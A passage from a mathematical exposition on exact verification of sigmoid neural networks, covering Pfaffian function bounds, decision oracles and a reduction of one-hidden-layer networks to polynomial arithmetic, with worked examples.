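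dReal returned "δ-satisfiable" for 558 problems, and Yices-TRA proved that at least 226 of them, or 40%, have no solution. Anyone who reads "δ-satisfiable" as "probably satisfiable" would often be wrong.

The comparison left out MetiTarski and ugotNL and did not report results for the MetiTarski problems separately, so we cannot tell whether Yices-TRA would beat MetiTarski's score of 530 out of 681. ugotNL found 427 problems satisfiable in a collection that draws on similar sources, which suggests that Yices-TRA misses many solutions. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues name certificate methods as a promising addition.

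Yices-TRA solved far more unsatisfiable problems than MathSAT in the first ten seconds, but MathSAT had almost caught up by the end. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues suspect that straight lines need more rounds of refinement but scale better than high-degree polynomials. They propose a solver that adjusts the degree automatically. The two modes of Yices-TRA together still left 1,440 of the 2,512 problems (57%) without an exact answer.

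## What do the algorithms for Pfaffian functions achieve, and what do they assume?

The algorithms for Pfaffian functions accept any number of variables and exponentials nested to any depth, so they cover every sigmoid network. Their running times have explicit bounds, but most of the algorithms assume an oracle that decides whether a system of equations and inequalities has a solution, which is usually the question we want to answer about a network.

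### Pfaffian chains

The order-one functions of the Sturm method, such as e^x and the sigmoid, belong to a much larger class, the Pfaffian functions, which Askold Khovanskii introduced at the end of the 1970s. Gabrielov and Vorobjov, in *Complexity of Computations with Pfaffian and Noetherian Functions*, define a Pfaffian chain as a list of analytic functions f₁, …, fᵣ on an open domain whose partial derivatives have the form

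∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ = Pᵢⱼ(x, f₁(x), …, fⱼ(x)),

where every Pᵢⱼ is a polynomial. The derivative of a function may therefore involve the variables, the function itself and earlier functions in the list, but no later ones. A Pfaffian function is a polynomial in the variables and the members of a chain. Three numbers describe it:

- the order r, which is the number of functions in the chain
- the chain's degree α, which is the largest degree of any Pᵢⱼ
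- the function's own degree β, as a polynomial in the variables and the chain

| function | chain | r | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^x | e^x | 1 | 1 |
| e^(e^x) | e^x, e^(e^x) | 2 | 2 |
| ln x, for x > 0 | 1/x, ln x | 2 | 2 |
| σ(w·x + b) | σ(w·x + b) | 1 | 2 |

The last row is a neuron with several inputs, where w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The neuron's partial derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ(σ − σ²), so one function is enough for the chain.

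Sine and cosine do not form a chain, because each one's derivative involves the other, so neither can come first. No other chain can define them on the whole real line, because a Pfaffian function there has only finitely many isolated zeros, and sine and cosine have infinitely many. But cosine is Pfaffian on a suitable bounded interval.

A semi-Pfaffian set consists of the points that satisfy some combination of conditions f = 0 and g > 0, where all the functions share one chain. An example is the set of inputs between 0 and 1 at which the two-neuron network N(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(2x) exceeds 3/5. The designer's property holds if this set is empty.

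### Khovanskii's bound

Take n equations f₁ = … = fₙ = 0 in n variables, with a common chain, and let βᵢ be the degree of fᵢ. Khovanskii proved that the number of non-degenerate solutions is at most

2^(r(r−1)/2) · β₁⋯βₙ · (min(n, r)α + β₁ + … + βₙ − n + 1)^r.

A solution is non-degenerate if the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives is not zero there. With one equation in one variable, this means that the solution is a simple zero. For 3x − e^x = 0, the numbers n, r, α and β are all 1, so the bound is 2, which equals the number of solutions.

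*Khovanskiĭ's Bézout-type Theorem for Pfaffian Functions* (Lotz and Natarajan, 2026) gives a self-contained proof of the theorem. The equation e^x = 3x illustrates its main idea. The solutions are where the line y = 3x crosses the graph of e^x. That graph is one of the curves y = c·e^x, which together fill the plane, and the curve through a point (x, y) has slope y there. Along the line, c = 3x·e^(−x), which equals 1 at every crossing. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of c along the line is zero somewhere between any two crossings, and there the line is tangent to one of the curves. Because the line has slope 3, this can happen only where y = 3, at the point (1, 3). With only one such point, there are at most two crossings.

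The tangency condition y = 3 is a polynomial equation, so the exponential has disappeared. In general, each round of the proof replaces the last function in the chain with a new variable, which shortens the chain by one, and adds an equation for the tangencies. After r rounds only polynomials remain, and by Bézout's theorem the number of their non-degenerate common solutions is at most the product of their degrees. The new equation's degree can be about as large as the sum of the earlier degrees, so this sum roughly doubles in each round. The repeated doubling produces the factor 2^(r(r−1)/2).

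Lotz and Natarajan also improve the bound slightly by replacing n in min(n, r) with the number of variables that occur in the chain. This helps when a query has many variables but only a few are inputs to neurons.

The bound depends on how we write the equation. For N(x) = 3/5 we can use the chain σ(x), σ(2x), with r = 2, α = 2 and β = 1, which gives a bound of 18. If we clear denominators instead, we get 2e^(3x) − 8e^(2x) + 7e^x − 3 = 0. The chain is then e^x, with β = 3, and the bound is 12. The equation has only one solution, because N is increasing.

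### The count for a network

Each sigmoid neuron adds one function to the chain, so ten neurons give a factor of 2^45, about 3.5 × 10^13, before we take the degrees into account.

Suppose a network N has one input x, one hidden layer of r neurons, and an output that is a weighted sum of theirs. Khovanskii's bound on the number of inputs with a given output t is then 2^(r(r−1)/2) · 3^r. An elementary argument also gives a bound in this simple case. Clearing denominators in N(x) = t leaves a sum of at most 2^r exponentials, which has at most 2^r − 1 zeros by repeated use of Rolle's theorem, unless it is zero everywhere.

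| neurons | factor 2^(r(r−1)/2) | Khovanskii's bound | elementary bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 248,832 | 31 |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 2.1 × 10^18 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10^57 | 5.5 × 10^66 | 1,048,575 |

Khovanskii's bound is far from the truth here, but it also applies where the elementary argument does not. If a second-layer neuron computes s₂ = σ(u·s₁ + c) from a first-layer neuron s₁, its derivative is

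u(s₁ − s₁²)(s₂ − s₂²).

This has degree 4, so α rises from 2 to 4, but the neuron still adds only one function to the chain. For ten neurons in two layers with one input, the bound is about 3.4 × 10^20.

More inputs raise the bound further. Finding the largest output over a rectangle of inputs requires the interior points where both partial derivatives are zero. With ten neurons in one layer, these derivatives have degree 2, and the bound is 2^45 · 2 · 2 · 7^10, or about 4 × 10^22.

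### Splitting a set into smooth pieces

Bounds of this kind also determine when an algorithm can stop differentiating. Gabrielov and Vorobjov use them in *Complexity of Stratifications of Semi-Pfaffian Sets* to split a semi-Pfaffian set into smooth, non-overlapping pieces called strata. The input describes the set by equations and strict inequalities, and the output describes each stratum in the same way.

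Take the set where f(x) = e^x − 1 − x is zero. The algorithm sorts its points by the first derivative that is not zero, which gives three systems:

- f = 0 and f′ ≠ 0
- f = 0, f′ = 0 and f″ ≠ 0
- f = 0, f′ = 0 and f″ = 0

It can stop at f″ because a theorem by Gabrielov limits the multiplicity of an isolated zero, using the same formula as Khovanskii's bound. Here the limit is 2, so if f, f′ and f″ were all zero at one point, f would be zero everywhere nearby.

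The algorithm does all of this with polynomial algebra. It writes y for e^x and uses the rule y′ = y to obtain f′ = y − 1 and f″ = y. It needs no oracle because it never computes a value of e^x. But it also does not determine that the first and third systems have no solutions, or that the second has only the solution x = 0.

For a set described by N conditions in n variables, Gabrielov and Vorobjov's survey gives the bound 3^N · N^(n+1) · B on the number of steps, where

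B = (α + β + 1)^((r+1)^O(n)).

B is doubly exponential in the number of variables. If that number is fixed, B is singly exponential in r, and if r is also fixed, B is polynomial in the degrees. For ten neurons in one layer with two inputs, B would be 4^121, or about 7 × 10^72, even if the O(n) in the exponent were just n.

The factor 3^N arises because each function can be positive, negative or zero, and the algorithm treats every combination separately. With an oracle, it can build the combinations one function at a time and drop those that have no solution, which usually leaves far fewer. For 20 functions of the form a + bx + c·e^x, at most 25 million of the about 3.5 billion combinations can occur. With the oracle, the bound on the number of steps falls to N^(n+r) · B.

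### What the oracle has to answer

The oracle decides whether a system of equations and inequalities between Pfaffian functions has a real solution in the domain. It does not have to supply a solution. Gabrielov and Vorobjov assume that the answer is always correct and do not specify how the oracle finds it.

The oracle in *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* only gives the sign of a function at an algebraic number, and the algorithm itself searches for solutions. Gabrielov and Vorobjov's oracle also does the search.

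Some tasks can do without it:

| task | oracle needed? |
|---|---|
| stratification, if some strata may be empty | no |
| closure of a set (the set and its limit points in the domain) | no |
| frontier of a set (the points of the closure outside the set) | yes |
| list of all sign combinations that occur | yes |
| cell decomposition of a projection | yes |

The closure algorithm again relies on polynomial arithmetic. To test whether a point p is in the closure, it replaces each function with its Taylor polynomial at p, using a bound on multiplicities to determine how many terms are enough. The coefficients are polynomials in p and in the values of the chain at p. If we treat these values as free variables, ordinary quantifier elimination produces a description of the closure.

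A similar method can eliminate "for all sufficiently small y" from formulas on a bounded region, although "for all y" cannot be eliminated in general. The points where a network's output has a local maximum can therefore be described without quantifiers. We can write down this description without learning whether any such points exist.

Gabrielov and Vorobjov also assume a machine that can add, multiply and compare real numbers exactly. They count each operation and each call to the oracle as one step, so their bounds leave out the time the oracle would need.

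For the two-neuron network, one call to the oracle would settle the query "0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and N(x) > 3/5", and stratifying the set first would not help. The algorithms reduce more complicated questions to queries of this kind, which they rely on the oracle to answer.

### Formulas with quantifiers

Putting "there exists u" in front of a formula projects the set it describes onto the remaining variables. The result is called a sub-Pfaffian set. Projections of sets defined by polynomials again have a description without quantifiers, but sub-Pfaffian sets may not. Osgood's example consists of the points (x, y, z) in a cube for which

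there is a u between 0 and 1 with y = xu and z = xe^u.

This is a two-dimensional surface. A description without quantifiers would need an equation F(x, y, z) = 0 that holds on the surface, with F analytic and not identically zero. If such an F exists near the origin, we can group its Taylor series by total degree into parts F₀, F₁, F₂, …. On the surface, the part of degree d equals x^d · F_d(1, u, e^u). Since the sum is zero for all small x, F_d(1, u, e^u) must be zero for every d and all u between 0 and 1. But e^u satisfies no nontrivial polynomial equation with polynomial coefficients in u, so every F_d is the zero polynomial and F is identically zero, which is a contradiction.

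Gabrielov and Vorobjov, in *Complexity of cylindrical decompositions of sub-Pfaffian sets*, get around this by allowing "there exists" in the output. Their algorithm takes a semi-Pfaffian set in a closed cube and a projection, and cuts the projected cube into cells that are each entirely inside or entirely outside the projected set. CAD does the same for polynomials, but the results of its projection steps never need quantifiers.

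The algorithm finds the boundaries of cells from critical points. The survey illustrates this with the sphere x₁² + x₂² + x₃² = 1/2, projected onto the (x₁, x₂)-plane. The sphere's tangent plane is vertical exactly at the points that project to the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1/2, the edge of the projection. The circle has vertical tangents at x₁ = ±1/√2. These two values cut the x₁-axis into five pieces, counting the two points themselves, and the circle cuts the vertical strips above them. This divides the square from −1 to 1 into 13 cells.

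The outside cells describe the complement, again with only "there exists" quantifiers. Since "for all" means "there is no counterexample", the algorithm can remove alternating quantifiers one block at a time if all variables have bounded ranges. This leaves a single question of the form "is there a solution?", which the oracle answers. The running time, the number of cells and the size of their descriptions are doubly exponential in n³.

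For Pfaffian functions in general, nobody knows whether sub-Pfaffian sets are o-minimal without bounded ranges, as Vorobjov (2026) notes in *An exponential Łojasiewicz inequality for semi-Pfaffian sets*. O-minimality implies that every such set has finitely many connected pieces and that complements stay in the class. Gabrielov, in *Relative Closure and the Complexity of Pfaffian Elimination*, works with a larger class called limit sets, which is o-minimal. Any formula with quantifiers and Pfaffian functions defines a limit set, and the formula's size limits how complicated the set can be. For formulas with only polynomials and e^x, Wilkie's theorem establishes o-minimality even without bounded ranges, and network inputs usually have bounded ranges anyway.

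### Systems with one exponential

For one class of functions, an algorithm can replace the oracle. Vorobjov (1989), in *Deciding consistency of systems of polynomial in exponent inequalities in subexponential time*, gives an algorithm that decides whether a system of inequalities has a real solution when every exponential is a power of the same e^(h(x₁, …, xₙ)). The Sturm method covers the same class. Vorobjov's page at PDMI, a mathematics institute in St Petersburg (*Nicolai Vorobjov*), lists a 1992 journal article on the complexity of the same problem.

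For k inequalities with degrees below d and integer coefficients of at most 2^M in absolute value, the running time is polynomial in M and

(nkd)^(n⁴).

With three inequalities, two variables and d = 3, this expression is 18^16, or about 10^20. With three variables it is 27^81, or about 10^116. The bound still grows much more slowly with n than the doubly exponential bound for the Sturm method.

Gabrielov and Vorobjov replace the oracle with this algorithm. The resulting stratification procedure needs no unproved assumption and outputs only non-empty strata. Its running time is doubly exponential in n.

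The two-neuron network belongs to this class, but a network with neurons σ(x₁) and σ(x₂) does not fit directly, because it needs two separate exponentials.

### Better bounds for cell decompositions

The older cell decomposition takes much more computation when it has to be applied repeatedly, as it does for a formula with several alternating quantifiers. Describing a cell can take more variables than the original formula has, and the number of extra variables depends on the degrees of the functions. The complexity of the next application is doubly exponential in the number of variables, so the total bound is no longer polynomial in the degrees.

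Binyamini and Vorobjov (2020), in *Effective cylindrical cell decompositions for restricted sub-Pfaffian sets*, describe sets differently, so that the number of variables in the description of a cell no longer depends on the degrees. They build each set from projections of single connected components. For example, x² = 1 + y² describes a curve with two branches, and they can use the right-hand branch without adding a condition to exclude the left-hand one.

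If the chain and the format (roughly, the number of variables) are fixed, the number of cells is polynomial in the number of sets and their degrees. The same holds for formulas with any arrangement of quantifiers, if their nesting depth is also fixed. Binyamini and Vorobjov derive the first polynomial bound of this generality on the number of connected pieces and holes in such a set. They also avoid the change of coordinates that the older method needs.

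However, describing a component by a formula is harder than naming it. The only known way to write such a formula is to compute a cell decomposition by the older method, which brings back the dependence on the degrees. A better bound on the number of cells therefore does not by itself give a faster program.

Later papers use and extend these bounds:

- *An effective Pila-Wilkie theorem for sets definable using Pfaffian functions* (2023) uses the new cell decomposition to count points with rational coordinates on sub-Pfaffian sets.
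- *Rolle models in the real and complex world* (2023) names the 2020 result as the main motivation for sharply o-minimal sets, an abstract framework that keeps track of format and degree.
- *Log-Noetherian functions* (2024) shows how to extend Gabrielov and Vorobjov's approach to a larger class of functions.

These results limit the size and shape of sets, but none of them supplies the oracle.

### Why a finite bound does not decide the question

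A search for an equation's solutions can stop once it has found as many as a known upper bound allows. For 3x = e^x the bound is two, and sign changes reveal both solutions. For N(x) = 3/5 the bound is 12 but there is only one solution, so a search would never reach the bound.

Khovanskii's formula also does not depend on the coefficients. It gives a bound of 2 for every equation cx = e^x with c ≠ 0, including c = 2.718281828, where there is no solution, and c = e, where the only solution is degenerate and is not counted.

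Telling such cases apart requires a known gap around zero. The best-known estimate of this kind is the Łojasiewicz inequality. For a Pfaffian function f, it says that near the set where f is zero,

|f(x)| ≥ C · (distance from x to that set)^q.

Gabrielov's version gives an explicit upper bound for the exponent q in terms of n, r, α and β, but it only guarantees that some positive constant C exists. Even with an explicit C, the inequality would give no information about a function that comes very close to zero without reaching it, such as e^x − 2.718281828x.

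Vorobjov's 2026 paper extends the inequality to sets that touch the edge of the functions' domain, where a power of the distance no longer works as a lower bound. For example, e^(−1/x), defined for x > 0, falls below every power of x as x approaches 0. The new lower bound is the reciprocal of an iterated exponential of (distance)^(−N). The chain lengths determine how many exponentials are nested, but the theorem establishes only that a suitable whole number N exists.

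Neither inequality gives a gap that a program could compute from the coefficients. If Schanuel's conjecture holds, Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm can serve as the oracle for systems with only polynomials and e^x, a class that includes all sigmoid networks. Gabrielov and Vorobjov wrote in their work on stratification that it is unclear whether any algorithm can decide if an arbitrary Pfaffian system has a solution.

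## Can a sigmoid network with one hidden layer be checked exactly?

A sigmoid network with one hidden layer can be checked exactly if its weights and biases are rational and the property involves the inputs only through linear conditions, such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 or x₁ ≤ x₂. A substitution then turns every neuron into a fraction of polynomials, and the only transcendental number left is a root of e. Lindemann's theorem is enough to decide the resulting sentence, however many inputs and neurons the network has.

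The substitution comes from the proof of a theorem in *Verisig*. The theorem has a condition that almost no network with rational parameters meets, but we can remove this condition.

### The theorem in *Verisig*

In a network with one hidden layer, each output is a weighted sum of the sigmoid neurons' values, plus a constant. The constant inside a neuron is called its bias. The theorem requires rational weights in the hidden layer and an interval from αⱼ to βⱼ for each input xⱼ. The task is to decide whether every output the network can produce satisfies a given property, which can be any formula of polynomial arithmetic about the outputs.

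Take the neuron σ(x₁/2 − x₂ + b). Let N be a common denominator of the weights, here 2, and set

tⱼ = e^(−xⱼ/N).

Then e^(−x₁/2) is t₁ and e^(x₂) is 1/t₂², so the neuron computes

1/(1 + e^(−b)·t₁/t₂²) = t₂²/(t₂² + e^(−b)·t₁).

The inputs now occur only through t₁ and t₂. Since tⱼ falls as xⱼ rises, the condition αⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ βⱼ becomes e^(−βⱼ/N) ≤ tⱼ ≤ e^(−αⱼ/N). All denominators are positive, so we can multiply through to remove them. This leaves a sentence about polynomials in the tⱼ, but some of its constants are exponentials, namely e^(−b) for each bias b and the bounds on the tⱼ.

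The theorem assumes that e^b, e^(αⱼ/N) and e^(βⱼ/N) are rational for every bias b and every input j. The sentence can then be written using only polynomials, so Tarski's theorem applies.

The proof sets N to the product of all the weights' denominators, but their least common denominator also works and can be far smaller. For ten weights with two decimals each, the least common denominator is at most 100, while the product can reach 10²⁰. A smaller N gives polynomials of lower degree. With N = 100, a weight of 0.37 produces the power t³⁷.

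*Verisig* borrows its proof idea from a 1999 paper by Lafferriere, Pappas and Yovine on continuous-time systems. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2015) explain in *Decidability of the Reachability for a Family of Linear Vector Fields* that the 1999 paper reduced questions about some linear differential equations to polynomial arithmetic. In one case, time appears in the solutions only through exponentials of rational multiples of t, such as e^(2t) and e^(t/3), so powers of a single new variable can replace them. The only bound on time is t ≥ 0, which becomes a comparison with e⁰ = 1. But networks have biases and input bounds other than 0, which introduce irrational constants.

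### What the condition excludes

By Lindemann's theorem, if a bias or input bound b is rational, e^b can be rational only if b = 0. A network with rational biases and input bounds therefore meets the condition only if every bias is zero and every input interval contains only 0. Every hidden neuron then outputs σ(0) = 1/2, so the network has only one possible output and there is nothing left to verify.

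The theorem allows only biases that are logarithms of positive rational numbers, such as ln 2.718 ≈ 0.999896. These logarithms come arbitrarily close to every real number. *Verisig* calls the condition mild because a very small change to the parameters is enough to satisfy it.

This works if the property holds with some margin. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so replacing a bias of 1 by ln 2.718 changes the neuron's output by at most 0.00003. We can prove a slightly stronger property of the altered network and then subtract the possible error. We can round the input bounds outwards so that the altered box contains the original one.

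Without a margin, the altered network can give the wrong answer. Consider the property

σ(x + 1) + σ(−x − 1) ≤ 1.

The property holds for every x, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) makes the left side exactly 1. If we replace e by 2.718 and 1/e by 0.368, the biases become ln 2.718 and ln 0.368. The sum of two sigmoids exceeds 1 exactly when the sum of their arguments is positive. Here the arguments sum to ln(2.718 × 0.368), about 0.0002, so the altered network violates the property at every x.

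### Rational parameters need no perturbation

The constants do not have to be rational. Suppose all weights, biases and input bounds are rational, and let N now be a common denominator of the hidden layer's weights and biases. With

c = e^(−1/N),

every constant e^(−b) is an integer power of c, because Nb is an integer.

Input conditions need no further constants. We first multiply a linear condition by a common denominator, so that it has the form a₁x₁ + … + aₚxₚ ≤ d with integers a₁, …, aₚ and d. Taking exponentials of the negatives of both sides gives

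t₁^(Na₁) · … · tₚ^(Naₚ) ≥ c^(Nd).

The table shows some translations for N = 2, where tⱼ = e^(−xⱼ/2) and c = e^(−1/2).

| original expression | after the substitution |
|---|---|
| σ(x₁ + 3/2) | 1/(1 + c³t₁²) |
| σ(x₁/2 − x₂) | t₂²/(t₂² + t₁) |
| 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1/3 | t₁ ≤ 1 and t₁⁶ ≥ c² |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ + 1/10 | t₁²⁰ ≥ c²·t₂²⁰ |

As xⱼ runs through all real numbers, tⱼ runs through all positive ones. The original question is therefore equivalent to a sentence of polynomial arithmetic with one extra constant, c. The method for constants such as e^(1/2), which treats the constant as a free variable during elimination, decides this sentence without relying on any unproved conjecture.

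The property σ(x + 1) + σ(−x − 1) ≤ 1 is now easy. With N = 1, t = e^(−x) and c = 1/e, the left side becomes

1/(1 + ct) + ct/(ct + 1),

which is 1 whatever c and t are. The procedure recognises the tie by algebra and never has to compute a digit of e.

This stronger result does not seem to have been published. *Verisig* mentions that more general versions of its theorem may be possible. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti turn a power of e into a parameter in the same way for their problem about stochastic games, but they list neural network verification among the applications of Macintyre and Wilkie's conditional theorem. In October 2026, Kojelis and Lutz also described sigmoid network verification as decidable under Schanuel's conjecture, without treating networks with one hidden layer separately.

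The argument requires rational weights. With the weights 1 and √2, the neurons would contain both t and t^√2. Gan and colleagues have the same difficulty with differential equations whose solutions contain exponents like √2. Their method for isolating roots is complete only if the functions have no multiple roots, and they derive this condition from Schanuel's conjecture. Requiring rational weights hardly restricts actual networks, because every floating-point number is rational.

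### A network with two neurons

Suppose we want to prove that

σ(2x + 1) − σ(x) > 1/5 for every x between 0 and 1.

The weights and biases are integers, so N = 1, t = e^(−x) and c = 1/e. The two neurons become 1/(1 + ct²) and 1/(1 + t), and the interval for x becomes c ≤ t ≤ 1. Multiplying the inequality by 5(1 + ct²)(1 + t) gives

5(1 + t) − 5(1 + ct²) > (1 + ct²)(1 + t),

and collecting all terms on one side gives

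ct³ + 6ct² − 4t + 1 < 0.

We have to show that this holds for every t between c and 1. The second derivative of the left side is 6ct + 12c, which is positive there, so the graph curves upwards. A function of this kind takes its largest value on an interval at one of the two ends. It is therefore enough to check the ends:

- At t = 1, where x = 0, the value is 7c − 3 ≈ −0.425.
- At t = c, where x = 1, the value is c⁴ + 6c³ − 4c + 1 ≈ −0.154.

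Both are negative, so the property holds. The difference between the neurons is about 0.231 at x = 0 and 0.222 at x = 1, and larger in between.

A general procedure would eliminate t while treating c as an unknown between 0 and 1. This leaves two conditions, 7c − 3 < 0 and c⁴ + 6c³ − 4c + 1 < 0, which both hold when c is between about 0.287 and 0.429. Since 1/e ≈ 0.368 is in this range, the answer is yes. Neither polynomial can be zero at 1/e, so computing enough digits of 1/e was certain to determine both signs.

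If a property fails, a procedure such as CAD finds a sample value for each tⱼ, and xⱼ = −N ln tⱼ gives an input at which the network violates it.

### Several inputs and other kinds of question

Neurons with the separate inputs x₁ and x₂ need two exponentials, but here that only means two polynomial variables. As an example, take the claim

σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) ≤ 9/8 whenever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1/2.

The condition on the inputs becomes t₁²t₂² ≥ 1/e, and clearing denominators turns the claim into

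t₁ + t₂ + 9t₁t₂ ≥ 7.

The first condition implies that t₁t₂ is at least e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.6065. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so t₁ + t₂ is at least 2e^(−1/4) ≈ 1.5576. The left side is therefore at least 7.016, and the claim is true. The margin is small, since the largest possible value of σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) is about 1.1244.

The sentence needs one variable per input but none for the neurons, because we can write each neuron's output as a fraction in the tⱼ. But clearing the denominators of many neurons produces polynomials of high degree.

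Robustness and fairness both fit this form. For robustness, each input may vary by up to a fixed amount, so the allowed inputs form a box, and the network's label depends on which output is largest. For fairness, we compare two copies of the network that share all inputs except the sensitive one. Together, the two copies form a single network with one hidden layer.

The quantifiers may also alternate, as in asking whether, for every x₁ between 0 and 1, some x₂ between 0 and 1 keeps the output above 1/2.

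Other activation functions also work if they are ratios of polynomials in e^x. Besides the sigmoid, Kojelis and Lutz list the hyperbolic tangent, hyperbolic sine, hyperbolic cosine and exponential function. For example, the hyperbolic tangent of x is (1 − t²)/(1 + t²) with t = e^(−x).

The network may also have other layers if they use ReLU, the function max(0, z). In the toy network of Isac and colleagues, the two ReLU neurons before the sigmoid neuron receive x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃. There are four cases, depending on whether each of these inputs is positive. For example, if x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≤ x₃, the first neuron outputs x₁ − x₂ and the second outputs 0, so the sigmoid neuron computes σ(x₁ − x₂). In every case, the argument of σ and the conditions that define the case are linear, so the reduction applies. With k ReLU neurons, there may be up to 2^k cases. ReLU layers are also allowed after the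 sigmoid layer, because polynomial arithmetic can express them directly.

### Properties that use an input outside the neurons

In terms of t = e^(−x/N), the input x is −N ln t. A linear condition on the inputs loses its logarithms when we take exponentials, but most other conditions do not. The reduction fails, for example, in the following cases:

- The inputs must lie in a disc, as in x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. Robustness is therefore harder to decide if it measures changes to the input by ordinary Euclidean distance than if it limits each input separately.
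- The property compares an output with an input, for example to check that the network approximates the function x².
- A ReLU neuron sits beside the sigmoid neurons in the same layer, or a connection carries an input past them to the output.
- The network controls a machine. In one of the test problems in *Verisig*, a car's next velocity depends on its present velocity and on the output of a network that also receives that velocity.

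Isac and colleagues cite the theorem in *Verisig* as showing that verification is decidable for networks with a single hidden layer, and they do not mention its condition. In their own definition, however, a query may contain any condition P(x, y) on the inputs x and the outputs y together. If P may be polynomial, one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons is already as hard as Tarski's exponential function problem. The reason is that y = σ(x) is equivalent to

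e^x = y/(1 − y) with 0 < y < 1.

With one sigmoid neuron for each variable, polynomial conditions on the neurons' inputs and outputs can express any polynomial condition on the variables and their exponentials. These queries therefore cover every "there exists" statement with polynomials and e^x. A procedure that decides all such statements would solve Tarski's problem, by a result of Macintyre and Wilkie that Isac and colleagues also use.

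If the network may also contain neurons with the activation functions tanh and ln(max(0, z) + 1), linear conditions are enough. Isac and colleagues show that if σ(a) = tanh(b) = x for some x between 0 and 1, then

ln x = a − 2b + ln(x + 1).

Here a and b are the inputs of two neurons, and the equation uses them outside those neurons. With logarithms, multiplication can be expressed using ln(uv) = ln u + ln v.

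With only one input, the procedure for one exponentiated variable can sometimes be used, since it allows bare variables. It can decide σ(x) ≤ 1/2 + x/4 for x ≥ 0, where every constant is rational. It can also handle σ(x + 1) and σ(3x + 3) together with a bare x. Both neurons output 1/2 at x = −1, so substituting s = x + 1 removes both biases, and x becomes s − 1. Bounds such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 cause no difficulty, because x may stay in the formula.

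In general, though, the neurons output 1/2 at different points, and no shift removes all the biases. The property

σ(2x + 1) − σ(x) > x/5

involves x, e^(−x) and the constant e. The procedure for one exponentiated variable must know whether two different functions can be zero at the same number a. If their coefficients contain e, the resultants only show that a and e^a are both roots of polynomials whose coefficients may contain e. Lindemann's theorem does not exclude this. Every rational number a has this property, and nobody can rule out that other numbers do.

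Schanuel's conjecture would rule out irrational shared zeros. If a were one, 1 and a would be linearly independent over the rationals, so by the conjecture two of the numbers 1, a, e and e^a would be algebraically independent. But a and e^a both depend algebraically on e, so no two of the four are. If the conjecture holds, only rational candidates remain, and one can check each by substitution.

A property like this one often has an easier proof. For x between 0 and 1, x/5 is at most 1/5, and we have already shown that the difference between the neurons is greater than 1/5. If a single bound is too loose, we can divide the interval into shorter pieces and replace the x outside the neurons with its largest value on each piece. This method proves every true property of this form on a closed interval, as long as the two sides of the inequality are never equal there.

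### Thresholds on a sigmoid output

Many classifiers apply a sigmoid to their output as well, so that they return a number between 0 and 1 that users can read as a probability. Suppose a network computes an output u from one hidden layer and then returns σ(u). For a rational threshold p between 0 and 1,

σ(u) > p if and only if u > ln(p/(1 − p)).

The threshold 1/2 causes no difficulty, because the logarithm is ln 1 = 0. Comparing two such outputs is also easy, since σ(u₁) > σ(u₂) exactly when u₁ > u₂. But the threshold 3/4 introduces the constant ln 3, and 9/10 introduces ln 9.

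We can see the effect by feeding the earlier two-neuron network into a third neuron. The property

σ(5σ(2x + 1) − 5σ(x)) > 3/4 for every x between 0 and 1

means that five times the difference is greater than ln 3. For the threshold 1/5, five times the difference had to be greater than 1. We can therefore repeat the calculation with L = ln 3 in place of 1, which gives

Lct³ + (L + 5)ct² − (5 − L)t + L < 0 for every t between c and 1.

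The left side still curves upwards, and it is negative at both ends, about −0.155 at t = 1 and −0.013 at t = c, so it is negative everywhere between them. The property is therefore true, and a few digits of e and ln 3 were enough to prove it.

Computing digits is no longer guaranteed to be enough, because the values at the ends are polynomials in 1/e and ln 3, and nobody has proved that e and ln 3 are algebraically independent. Schanuel's conjecture would imply that they are. Since 1 and ln 3 are linearly independent over the rationals, the conjecture would make two of the numbers 1, ln 3, e and 3 algebraically independent, and these can only be e and ln 3.

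For the same reason, a user who has added e to de Moura and Passmore's library cannot guarantee that ln 3 is transcendental relative to e, which the library requires for adding ln 3.

If all biases are zero and the input conditions contain no constants other than 0, no power of e appears. Then ln 3 is the only transcendental constant, and a single one does not prevent an exact check. A second output threshold sometimes adds another. Checking whether the output lies between 3/4 and 9/10 involves ln 3 and ln 9, but ln 9 = 2 ln 3, so ln 3 is still the only one needed. The range from 3/4 to 19/20 requires both ln 3 and ln 19.

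The general problem is to find the sign of a polynomial in logarithms of rational numbers. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues write in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture* that many decision problems depend on variants of this sign test. Alan Baker's 1966 theorem covers the linear case. It implies that an expression such as a + b ln 3 + d ln 19, with algebraic coefficients, is zero only if all three coefficients are zero. No such theorem exists for products such as ln 3 · ln 19, but Karimov and colleagues note that Schanuel's conjecture would extend Baker's result to all polynomials in these logarithms.

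## What changes with a second hidden layer?

A second hidden layer applies the sigmoid to numbers that already contain exponentials. The simplest example is σ(σ(x)). With u = e^(−x), the inner neuron becomes the fraction 1/(1 + u), but the outer one becomes

1/(1 + e^(−1/(1 + u))),

which still contains an exponential. The substitution that reduces one hidden layer to polynomial arithmetic is therefore not enough. We can still check some two-layer networks without any conjecture, mainly those whose first-layer outputs range freely between 0 and 1.

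### One neuron in the first layer

Suppose the first layer has a single neuron s = σ(wx + b) with w ≠ 0, and the input x can be any real number. Then s takes every value strictly between 0 and 1. The second layer receives only s, so the rest of the network is a network with one hidden layer and input s, restricted to 0 < s < 1. The procedure for one hidden layer decides this case unconditionally.

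For example, we have already shown that σ(2s + 1) − σ(s) > 1/5 for every s between 0 and 1. If we put a neuron s = σ(wx + b) in front, the output is greater than 1/5 for every real x, whatever w and b are.

The method can also handle exact ties. Consider the claim

σ(σ(x)) + σ(σ(−x)) ≤ 2σ(1/2) for every x.

Both sides are equal at x = 0, so computing digits could never confirm it. The first layer seems to have two neurons, but σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so one is enough. With s = σ(x), t = e^(−s) and r = e^(−1/2), the claim becomes

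1/(1 + t) + t/(t + r²) ≤ 2/(1 + r).

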